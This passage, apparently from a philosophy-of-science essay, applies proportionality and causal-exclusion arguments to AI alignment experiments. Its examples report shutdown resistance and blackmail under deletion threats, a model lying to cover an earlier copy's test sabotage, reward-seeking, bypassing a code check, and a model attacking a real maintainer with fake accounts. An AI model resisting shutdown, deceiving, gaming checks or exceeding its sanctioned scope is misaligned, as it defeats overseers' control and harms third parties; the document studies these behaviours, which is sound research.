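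h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. Someone who doesn't know which version a run used has an uncertainty of h(0.113) = 0.510 bits about whether the model will resist. The information that the cause carries about the outcome is the average amount by which learning the cause's value reduces this uncertainty. The calculation also uses h(0.02) = 0.141, h(0.30) = 0.881 and h(0.16) = 0.634. The last is for threats of either kind, since 2% and 30% average to 16%.

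- No threat, restriction or replacement: 0.510 − (0.141 + 0.141 + 0.881)/3 = 0.122 bits.
- Replacement or not: 0.510 − (⅔ × 0.141 + ⅓ × 0.881) = 0.122 bits.
- Any threat or not: 0.510 − (⅓ × 0.141 + ⅔ × 0.634) = 0.040 bits.

Merging "no threat" with "restriction" loses no information, because the model behaves the same way in both. Merging "restriction" with "replacement" loses two-thirds of the information, because it averages rates of 2% and 30% into a 16% rate that is accurate for neither. The claim "threats cause resistance" is true here but too coarse, because it groups restriction with replacement.

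"Any bad news" is even less informative. Suppose the experimenters add a fourth, equally frequent version in which the model learns that a colleague's project has lost its funding, and the model again resists in 2% of runs. "Replacement or not" then carries 0.11 bits, "any threat or not" 0.05, and "any bad news or not" only 0.02.

Information alone can't show that a description is too detailed. If the experimenters had written each notice in ten wordings and the wording made no difference, a variable that recorded the exact string would carry the same 0.122 bits as "replacement or not". Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, use two scores. Specificity is the information divided by the uncertainty about the effect. Proportionality is the information divided by the joint uncertainty about cause and effect, so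 it falls when the cause has extra values that make no difference. A one-to-one match between cause and effect scores 1 on both.

In the original example with three versions, the joint uncertainty of the three-valued variable and resistance is 1.585 + 0.388 = 1.973 bits. The first number is the uncertainty about which version a run used, and the second is the uncertainty about resistance that remains once the version is known. If the variable is instead "replacement or not", the joint uncertainty is 0.918 + 0.388 = 1.306 bits.

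| Cause | Information | Specificity | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, restriction or replacement | 0.12 bits | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Replacement or not | 0.12 bits | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Any threat or not | 0.04 bits | 0.08 | 0.03 |

All the scores are low because what happens still depends mostly on chance, even after a replacement notice. Woodward's 2010 version penalizes distinctions that make no difference, as the proportionality score does, so it favors "replacement or not". His revised version measures only how fully the cause accounts for the effect, as the specificity score does, so the first two rows tie. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that the revision in effect gives up proportionality and relies on specificity.

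### Do general descriptions usually win?

Philosophers who defend higher-level causes, such as mental states, often claim that these are nearly always more proportional than the lower-level states that realize them. Gebharter and Eronen find that either level can be more proportional. The higher-level cause is guaranteed to be at least as proportional if the way it is realized makes no difference to the effect. They consider this condition fragile, because it fails even if a mental state leads to some effect with a probability of 0.7 when one brain state realizes it and 0.69 when another does.

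The condition surely fails for language models, because they often respond to wording, as happened with the two statements of legality in the funding email scenario. But a general description can have a higher proportionality score even when the condition fails. Suppose the threat of restriction had produced resistance in 4% of runs instead of 2%. "Replacement or not" would then carry slightly less information than the three-valued variable (0.106 bits against 0.108), but its proportionality score would still be higher, at 0.08 against 0.05. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that only empirical research can show how often the higher-level description scores higher.

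However, a general description can never be more specific than the detailed one it summarizes, because merging values cannot add information. At best, the two are equally specific, as in the table. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that a higher-level explanation can answer what-if questions as well as a lower-level one but never better, at least if we ignore practical advantages such as ease of use.

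These scores also need care because they come from a finite number of runs. In any such sample, the more detailed variable will look at least as informative as the merged one, and usually slightly more so, because it also picks up chance differences between the versions. With 100 runs of each version, chance adds about 0.002 bits to its lead on average, as much as the real difference between 2% and 4% added. A researcher who always chose the most informative variable would therefore include many details that reflect only chance.

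The scores also depend on how often each version occurs. Gebharter and Eronen use the actual frequencies in a population, but in a scenario experiment the designers choose the frequencies. The 12-factor study included far more replacement threats than any real office presumably would. If a company never threatened its agents with restriction, "any threat" would score the same as "replacement" at that company, even though the model would be the same.

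### Variables that nobody would choose

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionists have no right to assume that the candidate variables will be sensible ones, as they all have been so far. For example, a variable could have only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so every change in this variable goes with a change in whether she pecks. The variable therefore meets both of Woodward's 2010 demands as well as the red variable does.

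For any event, one can describe what happened in as much detail as desired and pair it with an equally detailed alternative in which the effect would not have occurred. For the replacement notice, the two values could be one exact email about replacement and one exact email about parking. If each email appears in half of all runs and the rates of resistance are 30% and 2%, this variable carries 0.12 bits of information about resistance, about as much as "replacement or not" did. Franklin-Hall concludes that the 2010 formulation gives no reason to prefer a general description to a very detailed one.

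Requiring the values to cover all the possibilities would favor "red or not" over "scarlet or cyan", which ignores every other color, but it would also favor explanations that scientists don't give because they provide almost no information about what actually happened. Sophie might also peck if somebody fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum, so the variable that covers the possibilities best has the values "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these". Franklin-Hall writes that explanations like this cause "a kind of explanatory hypoxia". The equivalent for a language model would be that it resisted because the prompt contained something that makes it resist. She also argues that balancing coverage against stability doesn't lead to the explanations scientists prefer either.

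Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that the step from scarlet to red differs from the step from red to the long list. For an interventionist, an explanation should identify changes that would have prevented the outcome. "Red rather than not red" contains all the information in "scarlet rather than cyan", because turning the target cyan is one way of making it not red. It also covers green and crimson, so the step from scarlet to red only adds information.

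Replacing "red" with the long list of possible causes loses information about which changes would have stopped Sophie from pecking. We learn from the list that she would not have pecked if the target had not been red and nobody had fed, tickled or stimulated her. We don't learn that changing the color would have been enough, since the list leaves open that she pecked because somebody tickled her. An interventionist can therefore prefer "red" to "scarlet" without having to prefer the list to "red". Similarly, replacing "the model resisted because of the replacement notice" with "the model resisted because of something provocative in the prompt" loses the information about which text to remove.

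Blanchard's argument covers only single events. He thinks that a list of everything that makes pigeons peck is a perfectly good explanation of why pigeons peck in general. Scenario experiments mostly support general claims, so Woodward's own reply is more useful here. Woodward distinguishes a list of separate variables from a single variable that lumps them together. An experimenter can tickle Sophie with or without a red target in front of her, and a blindfold would stop the color from having any effect without interfering with the tickling. Only an account with separate variables can represent these facts, so the lumped account shows less of what the pecking depends on.

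This suggests that researchers may merge two conditions only if they are alternative values of one variable, which means they can't occur together. Scarlet and cyan meet this test because a target can't be both colors all over, but a red target and a tickle don't, since they can occur together. The 12-factor study followed this rule by giving threats and goal conflicts separate terms in its regression instead of a single term for "pressure".

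The same test reveals a problem with the three-valued variable in the invented example. A notice could announce that the model will lose its permissions today and that a new system will replace it on Friday. Restriction and replacement can occur together, so they should be separate variables. The experiment had no runs with both threats, so its results don't show what the model would do if it faced both.

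Woodward's revised formulation also excludes the scarlet-cyan variable, because it omits how Sophie responds to every other color. McDonald would exclude it for a similar reason, unless the targets came from a factory that made only those two colors. Likewise, the variable with two exact emails fairly describes an experiment that used only those emails, but it is a poor basis for a claim about notices in general.

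These replies answer most of Franklin-Hall's objection, but they only help researchers choose between variables that somebody has already proposed. Perhaps the model actually responds to irreversible loss, which would include deletion and permanent memory loss but not replacement by a successor with its weights archived. Researchers who never think of irreversibility will not test it, and "replacement or not" may still look like the best description.

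Some philosophers would restrict the choice to natural properties, those that match real divisions in the world. Rubenstein's *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses such proposals, including Yablo's suggestion of trading naturalness off against proportionality. Blanchard points out that it is unclear how we could find out which properties are natural. This difficulty seems worse for language models, because the groupings people find natural may not be the ones a model responds to. Few people would have guessed that a model writing a comedy would put "I'm hooked on being accepted" and "I love being accepted" in different categories.

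### Whether the answer depends on who is asking

Our interests clearly matter when we choose which effect to explain. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, imagines a 32-pound picture that falls because its hook can hold only 20 pounds. The proportional cause of the fall is that the picture weighs more than 20 pounds. But the weight also determines how much the picture costs to ship and whether its owner can lift it, and 20 pounds has no special importance for either. Hitchcock would rather keep one variable for the exact weight and add a separate rule for each effect. This also makes the variable easier to use elsewhere.

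A threat of restriction might likewise leave the rate of resistance unchanged but make the model complain to its user more often. "Replacement or not" would then be the right description only for someone studying resistance, while the three-valued variable would also suit someone studying complaints. Woodward accepts that how detailed the cause should be depends on the effect being explained, and argues that every theory of explanation has to allow for this.

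It is more controversial whether interests still matter once the effect is fixed. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, argue that they do, because people often accept descriptions that lose information. Suppose smoking 20 Marlboros a day for ten years carries a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than smoking another brand. Proportionality favors a variable that records the brand. But someone who just wants to avoid cancer doesn't need to know the brand, since the advice is not to smoke at all.

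One proposal they discuss is to ask how much a person would pay to learn the value of the detailed variable before making a decision, and how much for the coarse one. If the two amounts are the same, the coarse variable is good enough for that person. In the example where restriction produces 4% resistance instead of 2%, a company that is deciding only whether to tell its agents about planned replacements has no reason to pay more for the detailed variable. For a company that sends its agents a million restriction notices a month, the extra two percentage points mean 20,000 more cases of resistance each month. The two companies need different descriptions of the cause, even though they are asking about the same effect in the same model.

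In his reply to Kinney and Lombrozo, Woodward finds this mostly plausible, but points out that some coarse descriptions lose almost nothing. The pressure of a thin gas depends almost entirely on its temperature and volume. Once those are given, further detail about its molecules hardly ever matters, which he calls conditional irrelevance. A physicist can therefore ignore the molecules without weighing anybody's interests. Where a description loses something, he doubts there is a single correct standard for how much loss is acceptable.

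Claims about threats to language models are probably much more like the cigarette example than the gas example. Wording, severity and the choice of recipient all seem to make some difference, so almost any summary will lose information. Whether a loss is acceptable can depend on people's interests, but its size is fixed once the effect, the alternatives and their frequencies are settled. For example, ignoring the difference between 2% and 4% then loses 0.002 bits.

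Readers can make this judgment themselves if researchers publish the rate for every version. In the funding email experiment, Kimi K2.5 disclosed its concerns to seven kinds of recipient at rates from 11% to 88%. If all seven are equally frequent, knowing the exact recipient gives 0.23 bits of information about whether the model will disclose. A two-valued variable that separates the board, the new investors and the prospective buyer from everyone else gives 0.19 bits, about four-fifths as much. This grouping is a good summary for most purposes, but it was chosen using these same rates, so it needs testing on new recipients. A regulator who wants to know how often such a model would disclose its concerns to a regulator can instead use the rate for that recipient, 23%.

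## From a difference in the prompt to a motive

A description of the cause of resistance can be perfectly proportional and still describe only a piece of text. On the motive reading, the cause is the aim of avoiding replacement, which is a different kind of cause. Interventionists can treat an aim as a cause in the same way as a drug or a sentence in a prompt.

### A motive as a variable

Let M = 1 if a model aims to avoid replacement during a run, and M = 0 if it doesn't. The motive reading is true if an intervention that changed M from 1 to 0 would have made resistance less likely. Nobody needs to know how to carry out this intervention, but it must make sense to change the aim while leaving other sources of resistance as they were. A model with M = 0 could still resist because it thinks its instructions require it to, because it is playing a threatened AI in a story, or because it has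 misunderstood the situation.

A replacement notice could give a model an aim that it didn't have before. Or the model could have had the aim all along, in which case the notice only changes what it expects to happen. Somebody who leaves a building when the fire alarm rings wanted to stay alive before it rang. To say that they left in order to survive implies that the alarm would not have moved a person who was indifferent to survival. If the aim was there all along, the motive reading makes a similar claim, shown here with invented rates of resistance:

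| | Does not expect replacement | Expects replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No aim to avoid replacement | 10% | 10% |
| Aims to avoid replacement | 10% | 30% |

Adding the notice moves the model from the left column to the right. If resistance rises from 10% to 30%, the model may belong in the bottom row, but instructions, role-play or confusion could produce the same rise in a model with no such aim.

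### The prompt as an instrument

Medical researchers often can't set the variable they care about either. A team studying whether exercise lowers blood pressure can't force people to exercise, but it can send free gym passes to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Suppose 50% of the people with a pass exercise, compared with 20% of those without one, and average blood pressure is 3 points lower in the group with passes. If the pass affects blood pressure only by getting people to exercise, the whole difference comes from the extra 30% who exercise because of it. Exercise therefore lowered these people's blood pressure by an average of 3/0.3 = 10 points. Statisticians call the pass an instrumental variable.

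With T for the replacement notice and R for resistance, as before, the same calculation for a notice that creates the aim would be:

Effect of M on R = [P(R = 1 | T = 1) − P(R = 1 | T = 0)] / [P(M = 1 | T = 1) − P(M = 1 | T = 0)].

This requires the notice to be assigned at random, to change how often the model has the aim, and to affect resistance only through the aim. The notice must also not remove the aim in some runs while creating it in others. The gym study would fail the third requirement if the pass also gave access to a sauna that lowers blood pressure.

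Suppose the notice raises resistance from 10% to 30%, and the share of runs in which the model has the aim from 0% to 40%. The formula gives the aim an effect of 0.2/0.4, or 50 percentage points. But if 12 of the 20 extra points came from role-play, the aim produced only 8, and its true effect is 0.08/0.4, or 20 points. If all 20 came from role-play, the aim had no effect.

The gym researchers can also count gym visits, but nobody can count the runs in which a model has an aim, so the denominator is unknown. The notice can therefore help show at most whether the aim has some effect, and only if the notice affects behavior through the aim alone. Dafoe and colleagues' survey experiments needed the same kind of assumption.

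If the model already aimed to avoid replacement before it saw the notice, the notice is an instrument for its expectation of being replaced. Even a perfect instrument for that expectation would establish only the representation reading, that the expectation affected the model's behavior. The motive reading adds that the expectation had this effect because the model aimed to avoid replacement.

### The shutdown experiments

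The best-known dispute about such a motive concerns the shutdown experiments with math problems. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, ran them first. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind used a modified version of Palisade's test, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model had to request math problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem, it received a message that the next request would shut the machine down, so making that request would prevent it from submitting its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made the request immediately.

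Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. Saving its work or submitting the answers early also counted as noncompliance, whereas Palisade's measure counted only successful sabotage, so the other 93% of runs were not necessarily all sabotage. When the first message warned the model that a shutdown might come and told it to comply, compliance rose to 84%. In the remaining runs, the model's reasoning always mentioned finishing its main task or at least not losing its progress.

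The researchers then told the model that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions. They also told it to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing. Compliance reached 100% and stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced with a newer one.

| Instructions | Machine shuts down | Model is also wiped and replaced |
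|---|---|---|
| Comply with a shutdown | 84% | not reported |
| Shutdown takes precedence | 100% | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied with both versions of the clarified instructions in every run, across 500 samples. The true rate of noncompliance could still be as high as about 0.3% when there are no failures in 1,000 runs, and about 0.6% when there are none in 500.

In a control experiment, the researchers went back to the unclarified instructions but ordered the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This is probably the most informative result, because a model that wanted to finish the task would have had less reason to resist after the task than during it, while a model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have had just as much.

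The wipe-and-replace result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers raised the stakes only after clarifying the instructions, when noncompliance had already fallen to zero. A threat may matter only when the instructions leave some room for resistance, as in the invented example with ambiguous and clear instructions. Filling in the missing cell in the table would show whether this happened here. Google DeepMind therefore doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. The team concludes that the models react so strongly to the wording of instructions that this test can't measure one.

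Palisade's results persisted, however. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The behavior depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. To the researchers' surprise, models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

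The two sets of results are compatible. An instruction not to interfere can be explicit without specifying what the model should do if obeying means leaving a task unfinished. Google DeepMind's wording did specify this, and in Google DeepMind's environment it worked better than Palisade's clarified prompts. Google DeepMind also tested only three models, and Schlatter and colleagues found large differences between models. A rate of 97% after an explicit prohibition is hard to attribute to confusion alone, but it is not evidence of a wish to survive either, because these models also had a task to finish.

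### Whether protecting a task is self-preservation

In the discussion of Google DeepMind's post, the two sides mostly agreed about why the models had resisted shutdown but disagreed about whether that explanation was reassuring. One critic argued that the models reasoned exactly as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts for systems with almost any goal. On this view, the models recognized that avoiding shutdown would help them, but gave more weight to explicit instructions when these were clear enough. Clearer instructions would then suppress one consequence of this reasoning, the resistance to shutdown, but leave the reasoning in place.

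A defender of the post distinguished a narrow form of self-preservation from a general one. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the model's current task. In the general form, training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whatever its task. The defender thought that instruction-following and narrow self-preservation were enough to explain the results, so the experiment provided no evidence of the general form.

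The critic replied that the danger doesn't depend on the general form, because each new instance of a model with no lasting aims can still work out that staying in operation would help with its current task. The defender thought this was much easier to manage, because an operator who controls a model's goals in each session can also add a rule that overrides them. The critic doubted that such rules would cover every harmful shortcut a capable system might find.

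Another participant suggested an experiment in which shutdown would conflict with a goal instilled by training instead of one stated in the prompt. One of the researchers expected stronger resistance in that case. An experimenter could give the trained model no task, announce a shutdown, and vary whether the prompt includes a rule giving shutdown priority. If the model resisted only without the rule, the critic would be right that resistance does not need a task in the prompt, and the defender would be right that a rule can still control it. If the model resisted even with the rule, the defender would lose their main reason for reassurance.

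This experiment would show what a deliberately instilled goal can do, but not whether existing models already have one. A simpler test for existing models would be to repeat the control experiment, in which the task is already finished, announcing a routine restart in one version and permanent replacement in the other. If the models behaved differently in the two versions, the difference would be hard to explain by the narrow form, since no task would be left to protect, but role-play could still explain it.

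### A note from an earlier copy

A model might also show loyalty to itself by protecting an earlier copy. Singh and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 an easy math test and a file of notes. In the notes, an earlier instance of the model explained that it had made the questions too easy to prevent anyone from accurately assessing the model for use in autonomous weapons. After the test, R1 had to say whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and it said no in 46.9% of runs.

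R1 might have done this because it objected to the weapons or because an earlier instance of it had done the tampering. To separate these explanations, the researchers kept the reason for the tampering the same but attributed it to an employee acting as a whistleblower. R1's rate of deception fell to 7.4%, while the rate in other models fell by no more than about half. When the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun, R1 almost always reported it. So R1 understood that the question covered the notes, and its deception depended on both who had tampered with the test and why.

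R1 may have simply found a note from itself more believable than one from the employee. To test this, Singh and colleagues checked how often its reasoning expressed doubt about the note, and found similar rates when the note came from the earlier instance (12.2%) and from the employee (16.6%). They concluded that R1 wanted to be consistent with its earlier self. When they repeatedly removed sentences about the earlier instance from R1's reasoning and let it continue, deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. This supports their explanation, although most of the deception remained.

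However, changing the source was not a clean intervention on a wish for consistency. The earlier instance had taken the same test and mentioned in its note that it had answered no to avoid detection, an example that an employee presumably couldn't set. R1 may therefore have copied the answer of a system in its own position, without caring about consistency as such. The note also ended with the hope that its reader would understand. Deleting that line greatly reduced the deception, as did replacing it with an invitation to decide for oneself.

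Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear what "self-consistency" involves. R1 may respond to any mention of an earlier instance, or it may infer that it shares the earlier instance's values and should act on them. The second would be much closer to a motive in the ordinary sense. The pattern also doesn't hold for all models. DeepSeek v3.2 generally deceived more for the whistleblower than for its earlier self, and which source it favored depended on the reason for the tampering.

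### Beliefs about the grader

If a motive can be identified by how behavior responds to a belief, researchers can try to change the belief directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking model does what it believes a grader rewards, even if its developers want something else. A grader is an automated process that scores a model's output, for example during training. The researchers define reward-seeking as the degree to which behavior is causally sensitive to beliefs about the grader's preferences, which is already an interventionist definition.

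The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that presupposed the grader's preferences. They did not put the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe the prompt or might recognize a test. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on it, so the model had no behavior to imitate.

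At first they changed beliefs about only one party at a time, and the method failed. They tested it on models they had trained to please a known party. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to follow European law, and adopted the style. A change meant to alter one belief had also altered another, just as the word "democracy" led survey respondents to imagine a richer country.

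The researchers solved this by making two parties want different things. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and a second copy learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The researchers used an early and a late version of o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training.

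| Version of o3 | Promises broken: grader rewards completion | Promises broken: grader rewards honesty | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version therefore followed the grader much more clearly. In the early version, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its level before the extra training, probably because all the documents discussed honesty and promises. This side effect should largely cancel out of the comparison because it affected both copies.

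A drawback of the design is that the two copies differ in two beliefs. Suppose that learning that the grader prefers completion to honesty raises the log-odds of promise-breaking by g, and learning the same about the leadership raises them by d. If these effects add up, the difference between the copies is g − d. A large positive difference means that the grader's preference outweighed the leadership's. But the small difference in the early version could mean that neither preference influenced the model much or that both influenced it almost equally.

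Højmark and colleagues require the change to affect only the model's belief about what the grader wants, which is essentially the assumption behind an instrumental variable. They can't rule out that something else in the documents favored one party. Their measure also doesn't show why a model seeks the grader's approval. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may want approval because it expects to be modified if it scores badly. Only the second motive would resemble an aim to avoid replacement.

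To adapt the method to that aim, researchers could teach one copy of a model that developers want concise code but replace models that write it and keep models that write wordier code. They could teach another copy the same thing with the two styles swapped. If both copies chose the style that keeps a model in service, a wish to please the developers could not explain their choices.

### Knowing that the target is real

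A security incident in July 2026 let researchers test the role of a belief that could have excused a model's behavior. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with real internet access. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the challenge and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations.

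During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have attacked because it believed they were simulated. If so, correcting the belief should stop the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, models periodically replace their history with a summary and continue from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and made up to 16 edits to it, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test or that the internet was real. They then let one copy of the model continue and asked another directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

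After about four edits on average, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its behavior didn't change, and with all 16 edits it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section explicitly ordering it not to attack, it continued the attack in only three of 25 runs.

This counts strongly against the excuse, because the edits changed what the model said about the target but not what it did, whereas a prohibition stopped most of the attacks. Still, Mythos 5 may have attacked without realizing it was harming a real person, rather than knowing and not caring. The direct question draws attention to the maintainer, but a model in the middle of a difficult task may never put the facts together. The models that attacked considered possible real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of their attacking runs, depending on the model.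 A manipulation check in a separate copy of the conversation can therefore succeed even if the edit didn't change the belief the acting copy relies on.

Singh and colleagues found a similar difference in the number-guessing task. After Kimi K2 Thinking had cheated by reading the file with the answer, it called this legitimate about 80% of the time, but never when they asked about the same behavior in the third person.

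Järviniemi and colleagues favor another explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such files too. Every argument that the researchers classed as clearly invalid was an argument for simulation. Less capable Claude models made fewer such mistakes, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that the motive was to complete the task, but call this hard to analyze.

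If they are right, the belief that the target was simulated was partly a product of the plan to attack, and correcting the belief would not remove the plan. The researchers also ran 100 new simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. When it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while Claude Opus 5's reasoning mostly cited scope or harm. This suggests that removing the obstacles would make Mythos 5 attack more often but make little difference to Opus 5. Experimenters could test this without relying on what either model writes.

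### Whether there is a fixed motive to find

Some researchers doubt that talk of motives belongs in this work. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. It argues that researchers in both fields relied too much on anecdotes, lacked a strong theory, and were too quick to attribute human traits to what they studied. It especially objects to describing behavior in mental terms when a simpler explanation might do. The comparison is relevant to prompt experiments because a well-known reanalysis of recordings of the chimpanzee Nim found that many of his signs followed prompts from his teachers.

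Researchers can answer the complaint about anecdotes with control conditions and large samples, as in most of the experiments above. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* offers a different answer to the complaint about mentalistic language. It defines motivations as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behavior across a variety of contexts. Under this definition, researchers can claim that a model has a motive without assuming that it is conscious or has a humanlike mind. The claim is false if the supposed motive explains only one scenario.

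The essay applies this to a case of apparent laziness. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to software, but the check rejected its work because the software already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check against its instructions instead of fixing the errors, sometimes remarking that fixing them would be a lot of work. If it was avoiding effort, it should have done this less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have said so when asked in the third person, but it never did. The researchers also let it choose how thoroughly somebody would review its work, and it never used this to hide what it had done. They concluded that the laziness was real, but found no substantial evidence that the model was knowingly working against its developer.

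A more radical doubt is that a model may have no stable aims for these tests to find. It has learned many patterns of behavior from its training text, including those of loyal assistants, puzzle solvers and threatened machines, and the context may select one of them. A replacement notice would then bring out the pattern of a threatened machine without revealing an aim the model already had. The essay mentions an experiment that fits this view. Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion, and its prompt included an instruction to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction lowered its rate of blackmail from 86% to 18%, although the threat of deletion remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning about shutdown also fits. In 89% of the runs in which it didn't comply despite the warning, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

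If a model aims to avoid replacement, it should look for another way to resist when somebody blocks its usual one, and should stop trying when no way would work. If it is continuing a familiar pattern, its resistance should depend more on the cues that evoke that pattern. In the 12-factor study, an action's chances of success had a weak effect on the models' behavior, which somewhat favors the second view if the models noticed that the action would fail.

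But a motive can be a cause without being active everywhere. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property a model has in a particular range of situations, since a model may think about graders when it writes code and not when it chats. An aim to avoid replacement could be limited in the same way. A context might activate the aim, which would then guide the model's choice of means while that context lasted. The motive reading would be true of those runs, even though the model had no such aim in most others.

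## Whether the network's activations leave higher-level causes any work

If a model aims to avoid replacement, the aim exists only as a pattern in the network's numbers, and the network carries out the same arithmetic whether or not anyone describes the pattern as an aim. So the numbers seem to produce the behavior without the aim contributing anything. The representation reading faces the same difficulty. Philosophers call this the causal exclusion argument, which Jaegwon Kim developed against the view that mental states cause behavior but are not identical to brain states.

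### Kim's argument

Suppose someone decides to raise an arm, and the arm goes up. A simple version of the argument has four premises:

1. Distinctness: the decision is not identical to any brain state, since different brain states could realize the same decision.
2. Supervenience: the decision can't differ unless the brain state differs too.
3. Completeness: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For the arm's movement, this is presumably the brain state on which the decision supervenes.
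4. Exclusion: if a state is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct state that supervenes on it causes that effect.

It follows that the decision did not make the arm go up.

Kim allowed an exception to the fourth premise. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes him as saying that an event can have only one sufficient cause unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets hit a victim at once and either alone would have been fatal. But it seems absurd that every deliberate movement has two sufficient causes in this way. List and Menzies also point out in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* that the comparison is poor, because we can't ask what the brain state would have done without the decision it realizes, as we can ask what one bullet would have done without the other.

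Let A be the activations that a language model computes from the prompt, and let S be 1 if the model registers a threat and 0 if it doesn't. S supervenes on A but is not identical to any one pattern of activations, because an English notice and a French one produce different patterns. Together with the weights, A fixes the probability of every possible next word. The fourth premise therefore implies that registering a threat contributes nothing to the output.

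Dualists deny that completeness holds for brains, and so do people who think that minds emerge from matter with powers of their own. In a network, completeness holds by construction. The software computes each number from the weights and earlier numbers by a fixed series of operations, and no operation takes "registers a threat" as an input. Random sampling doesn't change this, because the draw doesn't depend on S either. A language model is therefore a cleaner case for Kim's argument than a person is.

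### Where the argument applies

The argument doesn't undermine the text reading. The notice is in the prompt before the model computes any activations from it, so the activations are a later link in the same causal chain. A match that lights a fuse is still a cause of the explosion that follows. List and Menzies limit the exclusion principle to properties related by supervenience because properties at different points in a causal chain can all be causes of its outcome.

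The worry arises in two other places. The first is the prompt, where the notice is both an exact string of tokens and a threat. Given the language and the rest of the prompt, whether the notice is a threat supervenes on the string, and the network receives only the string. The second is inside the network, between S and A. A motive raises the same problem as S, although it may supervene on the weights as well as the activations if training gave the model an aim that only some prompts trigger.

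Comparing runs with and without a notice can't settle either case. The threat and the string appear together, and S can't change without A.

### Baumgartner's objection

Several philosophers, including Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, proposed that interventionists could answer Kim by changing the higher-level state and seeing whether the behavior changes. But Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, argues that Woodward's original definitions make such an experiment impossible.

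Suppose researchers change S from 1 to 0. They must also change A, because S supervenes on it. A affects resistance, but not through S, because supervenience is not a causal relation and A does not cause S. The change therefore affects resistance by a route that bypasses S, which an intervention on S must not do. The same is true of every possible change to S, so no intervention on S is possible. For Woodward, a cause is something on which an intervention is possible, so S does not cause resistance.

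This argument derives Kim's conclusion from supervenience, completeness and the definition of an intervention. Because it doesn't need an exclusion principle, Baumgartner considers its premises weaker than Kim's.

Leaving A out of the causal model doesn't help, because Woodward's definition of an intervention covers every cause of the effect, including those left out of the model. A definition that ignored omitted causes would give obviously wrong results. For example, if the model omitted atmospheric pressure, an experimenter who checked the pressure and set a barometer's dial to match would count as intervening on the dial, and the dial would count as a cause of storms.

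### Woodward's amended definition

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what to hold fixed. Under the amended definition, an intervention on a higher-level state may also change the lower-level state on which it supervenes, but researchers still have to hold the other causes of the effect fixed. S is then a cause of resistance if changing S, along with the activations that realize it, changes the rate of resistance.

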